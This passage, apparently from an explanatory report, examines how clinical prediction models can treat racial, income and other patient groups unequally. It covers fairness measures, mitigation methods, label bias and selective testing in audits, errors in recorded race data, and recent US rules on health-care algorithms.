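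Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that white and better-off patients may go to hospital more readily, so some of their readmissions happen when their risk is low. Black and low-income patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, and some of the "false positives" among them may have been people who needed to return to hospital but did not. A health system that treated all of these false positives as mistaken predictions would cut support for sicker patients.

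In Florida, refitting the model reduced the racial gap in missed cases from 18 points with the original published weights to 13. The gaps were also smaller in hospitals with many Black patients, but this was not a sign of better care. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for both Black and white patients.

### One study, two conclusions

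In a study of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery, which racial group fared worse depended on the measure. Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, trained four kinds of model to predict readmission among 112,077 patients. Of these patients, 67.2% were white, 9.2% were Black, 5.6% were of "other" race, and the rest had no race on record. AUROC, missed cases and false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model. Black patients had more false positives than white patients in some models, and "other" patients had more missed cases than Black patients in all but one.

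The four-fifths rule flagged only the "other" group, although error rates for Black patients differed too. The flag is consistent with the error rates for "other" patients, who had the fewest false positives, which suggests that the models selected fewer of them. Ahmed points out in his review that the "other" category may include people whose race staff recorded wrongly, and that the registry lacks data on social factors that might explain the differences. The study did not report calibration, so readers cannot tell whether the models underestimated risk for any group.

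### Overlapping groups and small numbers

A model can have similar error rates across races and across income groups and still perform badly for poor Black women. Detecting this requires comparing combinations of characteristics. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) compared combinations of race and sex in a model that predicted glaucoma surgery among All of Us participants. Sensitivity differed by up to 33 percentage points, false positive rates by up to 15 and selection rates by up to 20. These gaps were larger than those between races or between sexes alone. However, when the researchers adjusted for patients' other characteristics, the differences were consistent with chance.

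Chance can seriously distort estimates of sensitivity, because they are based only on the ill people in a group, who may be a small fraction of its members. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, an auditor needs about 92 ill people to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If 5% of the group is ill, the auditor needs data on more than 1,800 members.

Few combinations in a single hospital are that large. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in 4,400 intensive-care stays in Boston and divided the patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance into 30 groups of between 9 and 817. Half of the groups had five deaths or fewer. Sensitivity was 80.5% for all Black patients, 94% for Black women on Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "other insurance" category. But the 40% is based on two correct predictions among five deaths, and its 95% interval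 runs from about 12% to 77%. The interval for the Medicare group, with 17 correct predictions among 18 deaths, runs from 74% to 99%.

When an audit compares many small groups, the largest gap between any two is almost bound to look alarming, even if the model treats every group the same. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of 30 groups, and each group has five ill members. There is an 83% chance that the model will detect two or fewer of the five in at least one group, and it is almost certain to detect all five in another. The audit would then report a gap of at least 60 percentage points.

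The broad categories also hide differences between larger combinations, where the evidence is firmer. Among Boston patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", the false positive rate was 28% overall but ranged from 21% to 37% across four combinations with at least 24 deaths each.

### Changing a model to satisfy a measure

Developers who find a gap can act on the training data, on the fitting procedure or on the finished scores.

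*Reweighting* changes how much each patient counts in training, so that illness no longer goes together with group membership. A common choice is

weight = (group's share of patients × share of all patients who are ill) / share of patients who are both in the group and ill,

with the same formula for well people. In the two districts together, 30% of people are ill. An ill person would count 1.5 times in the affluent district and 0.75 times in the deprived one, and both districts would then appear to have an illness rate of 30%. This could be a sensible repair if the recorded difference came from unequal testing. If the difference is real, the model learns to underestimate risk in the deprived district.

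*Constraints* act during fitting. Instead of only maximising agreement with the labels, the computer minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

or minimises the error while keeping the gap below a limit. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the developer gives up for equality on the chosen measure.

*Group thresholds* leave the scores unchanged but flag people at a different level of risk in each group, like the separate thresholds for patients without laboratory results. The hospital could equalise sensitivity between the two districts in two ways. It could raise the affluent district's sensitivity from 60% to 90% by flagging 600 of the 800 people there with a 10% risk, which would find 60 more ill people but increase false alarms from 80 to 620. Or it could lower the deprived district's to 60% by no longer flagging 200 people with a 60% risk, which would miss another 120 ill people.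 Critics call the second option levelling down, because it makes the groups more equal by making one worse off and helps nobody.

*Recalibration* refits the scores for each group, typically with

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where log-odds is the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk) and each group has its own a and b. This does not normally change the order of patients within a group, but it moves people across a fixed threshold. It is the natural remedy when a model gives one group scores that are uniformly too low.

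Recalibration and group thresholds have different goals, which the impossibility result implies will often conflict. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 synthetic test runs. Group thresholds narrowed the equalised-odds gap in all 48, by 0.285 on average. Recalibration gave more accurate risks but narrowed the gap in only 19. The experiment shows how the methods behave, but because the data were synthetic, it doesn't show how often real models need them.

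### Attempts on stroke and intensive-care models

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) applied about a dozen fairness methods, singly and in combination, to seven kinds of model. They first used synthetic datasets, each with a known bias that one of the methods should correct. They then ran a harder test on real patients, predicting two-year stroke risk in 11,160 All of Us participants with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They trained the models in six states and tested them in five others where a larger share of patients were Black. The gap in the table is the equalised-odds gap between combinations of race and sex, on a scale from 0 to 1.

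| | Attempts that narrowed the gap | Average change in gap | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, one method | – | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Synthetic data, combined methods | – | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Stroke, one method | 22.3% | +0.072 | −0.011 |
| Stroke, combined methods | 26.2% | +0.163 | −0.048 |

On the stroke data, roughly three in four attempts failed to narrow the gap, and the average attempt widened it and made the model less accurate. The methods worked when they matched the bias in the data, but developers of a real model rarely know which bias their data has.

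Some combinations did well. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reweighting and training on samples balanced by group cut the gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. But the study tested so many combinations that the best would look good partly by luck, and the test set contained only about 350 strokes.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of fairness method. Before any adjustment, the random forest and a set of boosted trees both had an AUROC of 0.824, but their gaps were 0.063 and 0.500. A developer could have avoided most of the inequality without lowering AUROC by first comparing the gaps of ordinary models.

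Al Noman and colleagues' work on intensive care shows how one measure can hide the harm done by improving another. Reweighting brought the false positive rate close to zero in every ethnic, sex and insurance group, and the model kept good accuracy and AUROC. But its typical sensitivity in the ethnic groups fell to between about 15% and 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. False positive rates became more equal because the model raised hardly any false alarms, but it also missed most of the patients who died. The model still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

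Al Noman and colleagues got better results by retraining only the last part of the model on equal numbers of patients from all 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The false positive rate fell from 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients and from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients, while sensitivity stayed at around 80% or higher. They point out that balancing the groups did not guarantee this outcome, because the method controls how many patients from each group the model is retrained on, not the errors it makes.

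Correcting a model for one characteristic can also affect its fairness on another. Al Noman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yoon and Kwak of deaths in the same hospital's records, in which methods that targeted only race or only sex had side effects on the other. A developer who reduced a racial gap and checked only race could therefore miss a new gap between men and women.

### The case for net benefit

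If measures conflict and adjustments can hurt everyone, one response is to ask how much good the model does for each group. *Net benefit* counts the ill people a model finds and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much they matter:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people,

where t is the lowest risk at which treatment or testing is worthwhile. If t is 20%, the hospital thinks it reasonable to test five people to find one who is ill, so each false alarm cancels a quarter of a found case. The score in the example then has a net benefit of 0.10 in the affluent district and 0.30 in the deprived one. Raising the affluent district's sensitivity to 90% would cut its net benefit to 0.025, and lowering the deprived district's to 60% would cut its net benefit to 0.20. By this standard, both ways of equalising sensitivity are mistakes.

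The usual formula does not suit comparisons between groups, as Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, explain. If the hospital treated nobody, net benefit would be 0 in both districts, although twice as many people in the deprived district would go untreated. They therefore propose

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit,

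where p is the share of the group with the disease and λ is the proportion of the harm that treatment prevents. A group without any disease scores 1. If λ is 0.5, the affluent district goes from 0.80 without the model to 0.85 with it, and the deprived district goes from 0.60 to 0.75. The model has halved the gap between the districts by helping both, even though it fails equalised odds.

They applied this to a model that predicts diabetes within five years, using data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants. People with a predicted risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme, which they assumed would prevent 58% of cases. The table gives subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

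| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins the programme | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| The model chooses, using ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

The largest gain went to the group with the most diabetes. When the model did not use ethnicity, it underestimated the risk of Asian participants, and their gain shrank by 32 points, more than half. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off, so the size of the gap alone is not enough to judge whether a change is an improvement.

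A second model chose people for lung cancer scans. Without screening, the figure was 9,975 in the least deprived fifth of areas and 9,933 in the most deprived. With the model, it rose to 9,976 and 9,938. The gains were small in every fifth, but largest in the most deprived.

The groups' interests conflicted only when scanning places were scarce. At the recommended threshold, the model selected 4.8% of people. If the health service could scan only 3%, it could set a lower threshold for people in deprived areas than for everyone else. Across the best available choices of thresholds, the result for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 points per 10,000, while the result for the whole population varied by only 0.8. Favouring deprived areas would therefore have reduced the overall result only slightly, at least among these volunteers. Choosing between the two aims is a judgement about justice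 that the formula can't settle, though Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that a larger budget would remove much of the dilemma.

### The objection from patients' outcomes

Net benefit requires assumptions about t and λ, and it reduces every consequence to true and false positives. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) object that net benefit still measures predictions and leaves out what happens after the alert, such as an antibiotic that does not work. It also cannot represent a patient who would give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of disaster.

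Their alternative is to draw the whole sequence of decisions and events as a tree, attach a value to each possible ending, and calculate

expected utility = sum over endings of (probability × value).

They tried it on UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is 2% or more, the calculator recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter, which is unpleasant for the child. The 2018 version used race as an input. The 2022 version replaced it with the duration of the fever and any previous urinary infection.

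Removing race from the model significantly narrowed the difference in sensitivity between Black children and others. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Yet the average expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a model can become fairer in its predictions without becoming fairer in its results.

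The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With only 292 children, a real difference could easily go undetected. The gap in expected utility between the racial groups fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007. The researchers report that this change was not statistically significant, but the standard deviation they give for it is only a third of its size. The values in the tree also came from what an insurer or a family might pay for each event, so a missed infection that led to little further treatment would look like a mild outcome. This is the same error as using cost to measure need.

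## Why a biased model can pass an audit

Most fairness measures compare a model's predictions with patients' outcomes, which auditors usually take from the same kind of records that trained the model. If doctors miss more illness in one group, both the training data and the audit data understate how sick that group is. The model's predictions then contain the same error as the data used to check them, so the model looks accurate.

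### An invented audit

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, and in each, 100 people have the same disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in the well-served district but only 50 in the poorly served one. A hospital trains a model on these diagnoses and then audits the model against the same diagnoses.

| | Well-served district | Poorly served district |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flags | 100 | 50 |
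| Flagged, with a diagnosis on record | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, ill but undiagnosed | 0 | 10 |
| Flagged, well | 20 | 0 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that the records confirm | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The audit finds no difference between the districts, although the model misses 20 ill people in the well-served district and 50 in the poorly served one. It also counts as false alarms the ten undiagnosed people whom the model correctly flagged. A better model might flag 40 of the 50 undiagnosed people as well as the 40 with a diagnosis, which would raise its true sensitivity in the poorly served district to 80%. But the audit would count half of its flags there as false alarms, and a hospital using the audit to compare the two models might well keep the unfair one.

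The care management score would have passed such an audit, because it was well calibrated for cost in both racial groups. Likewise, in UK Biobank, which model looks best depends on whether the models are judged by later diagnoses or by blood results. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) measured the effect on medical images by judging a model first against careful labels and then against systematically biased ones. The biased labels misstated the performance gaps between age groups, an error the paper calls the "biased ruler" effect.

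Software that looks for the cause of a gap can fail too. Roy and colleagues planted biases in synthetic data, and in some runs their audit tool reported no material disparity. In 12 others it attributed the gap to noisy labels when the model was the cause. They advise auditors to decide before the audit which inputs might stand in for group membership, and to report that choice with the result.

### Checking only patients with a known outcome

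An auditor could instead leave out everyone without a test result. The labels are then *selective*, meaning that an earlier decision, such as whether to order a test, determines whose outcomes are in the data. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's exact risk. They then hid some outcomes and measured the model's performance on the rest.

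| | All patients | Mostly unclear cases have outcomes | Mostly clear cases have outcomes | Ill patients half as likely to have outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 63% | 85% | 75% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 75% | 63% | 85% | 61% |

The same model can therefore look poor or excellent depending on whom doctors test. If they tested mainly unclear cases in one racial group and mainly clear cases in another, an audit could report an AUROC of 0.68 for the first group and 0.91 for the second when the true figure was 0.84 for both. Selective testing could also hide a real gap between groups.

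When ill patients were less likely to have a known outcome, the measured AUROC and sensitivity stayed correct, but the measured calibration did not. The model appeared to overestimate risk even though all its risk estimates were correct. An auditor who responded by lowering an undertested group's scores would make the model underestimate that group's risk, which is the kind of error the audit was meant to find.

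Using a model in a hospital can also distort later audits of it. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to predict the results of common blood tests, then simulated an alert telling doctors not to order a test whose result the model could already predict. If doctors comply, the data no longer includes the tests that are easy to predict. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below its true value, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that was working.

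They propose withholding a random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and counting each patient whose alert was withheld as 20 patients. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUROC. Withholding a smaller share makes the estimate less precise, because a few patients then represent very many.

### Estimating errors for untested patients

Random withholding works because the hospital knows each patient's chance of having a result. With ordinary records, an analyst has to estimate that chance from the patient's characteristics and then weight each tested patient by the inverse of that estimate.

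Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of 50 patients with clear symptoms and 40% of 50 patients with unclear symptoms, so its true error rate is 25%. Doctors test 10 of the clear cases and 40 of the unclear ones. Among tested patients, the model makes 1 + 16 = 17 mistakes in 50, or 34%. Weighting each tested patient by the inverse of their chance of being tested corrects the estimate. Clear cases had a 20% chance, so each counts 5 times, and unclear cases had an 80% chance, so each counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 1 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 25 mistakes among 100 patients, which matches the true error rate.

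A *doubly robust* estimate adds a second model, which predicts how often the model under audit will be wrong about each kind of patient:

estimated error = average over all patients of [predicted error + t × (actual error − predicted error) / chance of a test],

where t is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest. The analyst predicts the error for everybody, then uses the tested patients to correct the predictions. Suppose the second model is poor and predicts a 30% error for all 100 patients. The tested clear cases lower the estimate by 10 points and the tested unclear cases raise it by 5, which gives 25% again. If the error predictions had been right and the testing chances wrong, the corrections would have averaged out to zero and the answer would still have been 25%. The estimate fails only when both are wrong.

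*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the method to a hospital that wants to evaluate a model from another hospital before using it but has no outcomes of its own. The extended method averages the predicted errors over the new hospital's patients. It corrects that average using tested patients at the original hospital, giving more weight to those who resemble many of the new hospital's patients.

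The method needs four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, testing has nothing to do with who is ill.
- Those characteristics imply the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient at the new hospital is almost absent from the old one.

Neither of the first two assumptions can be confirmed directly from the data. The first probably fails whenever a doctor decides whether to test a patient based on something nobody recorded, such as how unwell the patient looks.

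Ulichney and Coston tried the method on American intensive-care records, treating one hospital as the source and three others, with different mixes of age and ethnicity, as possible new users. When they simulated the outcomes and the testing, and so knew the true error, their estimate had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for selective testing, or only for the different mix of patients, could give misleading estimates. With real tests, the uncorrected error estimate for a marker of heart strain was significantly lower than theirs at two hospitals, including one with younger patients and more African American patients. The true error there is unknown because some patients were never tested. In further simulations, an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and illness made every method increasingly inaccurate. The study estimated errors for whole hospitals, so an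 auditor would still have to repeat the work for each group, with fewer tested patients in each.

### Unequal accuracy without unfairness, and the reverse

A gap in accuracy between groups would be hard to interpret even if every patient's outcome were correctly recorded, because error rates depend on a group's mix of patients as well as on the model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out how the best possible model would behave when groups differed in various ways. They found no case in which it was certain to be equally accurate for every group.

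The invented figures below show how often a model is wrong about three groups of 1,000 people.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% of 500 | 20% of 500 | 12.5% |
| Group B | 5% of 200 | 20% of 800 | 17% |
| Group C | 10% of 900 | 35% of 100 | 12.5% |

The model performs equally well for Groups A and B at each age, but its overall results are worse for Group B because that group has more old people. Members of Group C get much worse predictions than people of the same age in Group A, but this doesn't show in the overall results because Group C is younger. An auditor who looked only at the last column would therefore fault the model for its results in Group B and pass it for Group C.

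Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The auditor weights the whole population so that its mix of some characteristic, here age, matches the group's, and then calculates

unexplained gap = error in the group − error in the reweighted population.

If only Groups A and B existed, the result for Group B would be zero. If Group A had the same ages as Group C, the model would be wrong about 6.5% of Group A, compared with 12.5% of Group C.

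Controlling for age in an audit seems reasonable, but controlling for last year's medical spending could hide a gap that exists because one group got less care. A gap may also remain after controlling for a characteristic because the same fact implies different risks in different groups, as a reported family history of colorectal cancer did for Black and white adults.

A poor model can also pass the controlled comparison. If it has learned little about people with both diabetes and kidney disease, it may be equally wrong about all of them, whatever their race. Controlling for illness then removes the gap, even if most of these people belong to one group and the model errs because its training data included too few of them. Pfohl and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish such avoidable errors from unavoidable ones.

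These audits also assume that the data represent the population. If selection bias has distorted the data, both the usual comparison and the controlled one can mislead unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

Pfohl and colleagues' real-world test used American census survey data split by race and ethnicity, not health records. Differences in people's other characteristics explained much of the gap in accuracy between groups when a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance.

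### Wrong, missing and late entries for race

An audit by race also depends on the race field, which can be missing or wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) cites a New York City health system in which 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on record. Of the patients there who entered their own, 66.5% chose something different from their record. A survey at two other New York clinics found less disagreement, at 33% and 22%.

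Errors in recorded race and ethnicity are most common for patients who are not white. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a comparison of patients who had stayed in two hospitals. The hospitals usually recorded the same category for a white or Black patient, but agreement was very low for everyone else. Some clerks have guessed a patient's race or ethnicity from their surname or appearance, and many feel uncomfortable asking. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* reports that staff in England sometimes assume a patient's ethnicity and copy the entry into later records.

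The race field in health records is far from complete, even for Black patients. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which records correctly identified 70.9% of people who described themselves as Black and 83.8% of those who described themselves as Hispanic.

Random errors of this kind usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% for 1,000 ill Black patients and 80% for 4,000 ill white patients. If staff record 29% of the Black patients as white and 1% of the white patients as Black, the measured gap falls from 20 points to about 18. The gap shrinks only a little because the Black patients recorded as white are a small part of the white group. It would shrink more if the groups were of similar size. Errors that are not random could make the gap look larger or smaller. Gaps between income groups also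 tend to look smaller when auditors have only a neighbourhood score for each patient.

Race data can also arrive too late for an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices, all of whom eventually had a race on record. For 73% of them, that record reached the researchers' database late, and for over half the delay was at least 60 days. Patients with delays were older and less healthy, had more visits, and were more often white and less often Hispanic.

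The researchers then reconstructed what a check on the first quarter of 2018 would have found at the time, when 41% of the patients had no race on file. It would have underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had an HbA1c test by 5.6 percentage points. Errors in the national gaps between groups were smaller, averaging 1.3 points for this test, because the underestimates were similar in most groups. Errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while complete data showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates for a racial group were wrong by more than ten points. The study measured rates of diagnosis and testing, not model errors, but an audit that drops patients with no recorded race has the same problem.

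Gosciak and colleagues filled in missing race entries by estimating race from names and addresses, but this did not reliably reduce the errors. The method identified Hispanic patients well (AUROC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (0.68).

Auditors could also predict race from clinicians' notes, which a Toronto team tested in 2026. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from the University Health Network, reports that a model built to follow the structure of notes was more accurate and fairer than the others. Adding fairness rules during training reduced bias in some models but made others less accurate. Many of the gaps in performance came from how clinicians wrote the notes, so an auditor who fills in missing race data this way may bring the notes' biases into the audit.

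### Independent yardsticks

Auditors can use several yardsticks besides the recorded labels, and each has its own gaps.

| Yardstick | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A blood test or other measurement for everyone, or for a random sample | Disease that no doctor looked for | People who don't take part, and tests that read differently in different groups |
| Doctors' review of complete charts | Illness described in the notes but missing from the codes | Tests that nobody ordered, and unfair judgements in the notes |
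| Later events such as death, kidney failure or amputation | Severe illness, even without an earlier diagnosis | Milder disease, and cases that treatment prevented |
| Patients' own reports | Pain, symptoms and care they could not get | People who don't answer, and differences in how people describe symptoms |

A hospital may not know that a patient has died, even though death looks like the most reliable of these outcomes. Corbin and colleagues point out that a patient who never returns has no known outcome unless the hospital links its records to an outside source, such as the Social Security death index. Patients who lose their insurance or move between clinics are probably the most likely to drop out of the data this way.

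A small sample can reveal a large problem. If the hospital in the invented audit gave a blood test to 200 randomly chosen people in the poorly served district, it would expect to find about 20 with the disease, ten of them undiagnosed. With so few cases, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, but it would be clear that the records were missing many cases.

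### Who has to check

US federal law puts some of this work on hospitals and some on the companies that sell records software. In 2026 the government cut back the rules for both.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. A 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, from paper formulas to AI. It gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital searching for such tools would not have found the cost algorithm, which did not use race, although the general ban still covered the algorithm. Income and type of insurance are not protected characteristics.

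The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has since changed how it defines discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group much more than another. Unfairness from health records is usually of this kind, because it can arise without anyone intending it. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change will probably make biased models harder to challenge under either law. HHS still enforces both laws against other conduct, and in September it announced that it had found violations of both in admissions to Duke University's medical school (HHS, 2026).

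Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, vendors of federally certified records systems that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it. These included the intended patients, the training data, the known risks and how well the tool performed. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. The disclosures gave hospitals a way to ask what data a tool was trained on and which patients the data described, but they were not an independent audit.

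On 26 October 2026 the federal office for health technology, now called ONC, finalised a rule known as HTI-5 that removes both requirements. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the office dropped 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed, but still removed the AI disclosures. ONC says it aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The vendors' duties therefore still formally applied in early December, with only weeks left.

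Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers model clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool, with a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. Those hospitals treat many of the patients most at risk from a biased model, and probably have the least power to make a large vendor provide the information.

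Some states require hospitals or insurers to look for unequal care. Gosciak and colleagues describe a California law that makes hospitals file yearly equity reports with an action plan, the first due in 2025. Michigan's Medicaid programme links payments to narrowing racial gaps on five measures, including HbA1c testing. In the paper's account, neither scheme tests prediction models, and both rely on patients' race being recorded correctly when the report is due.
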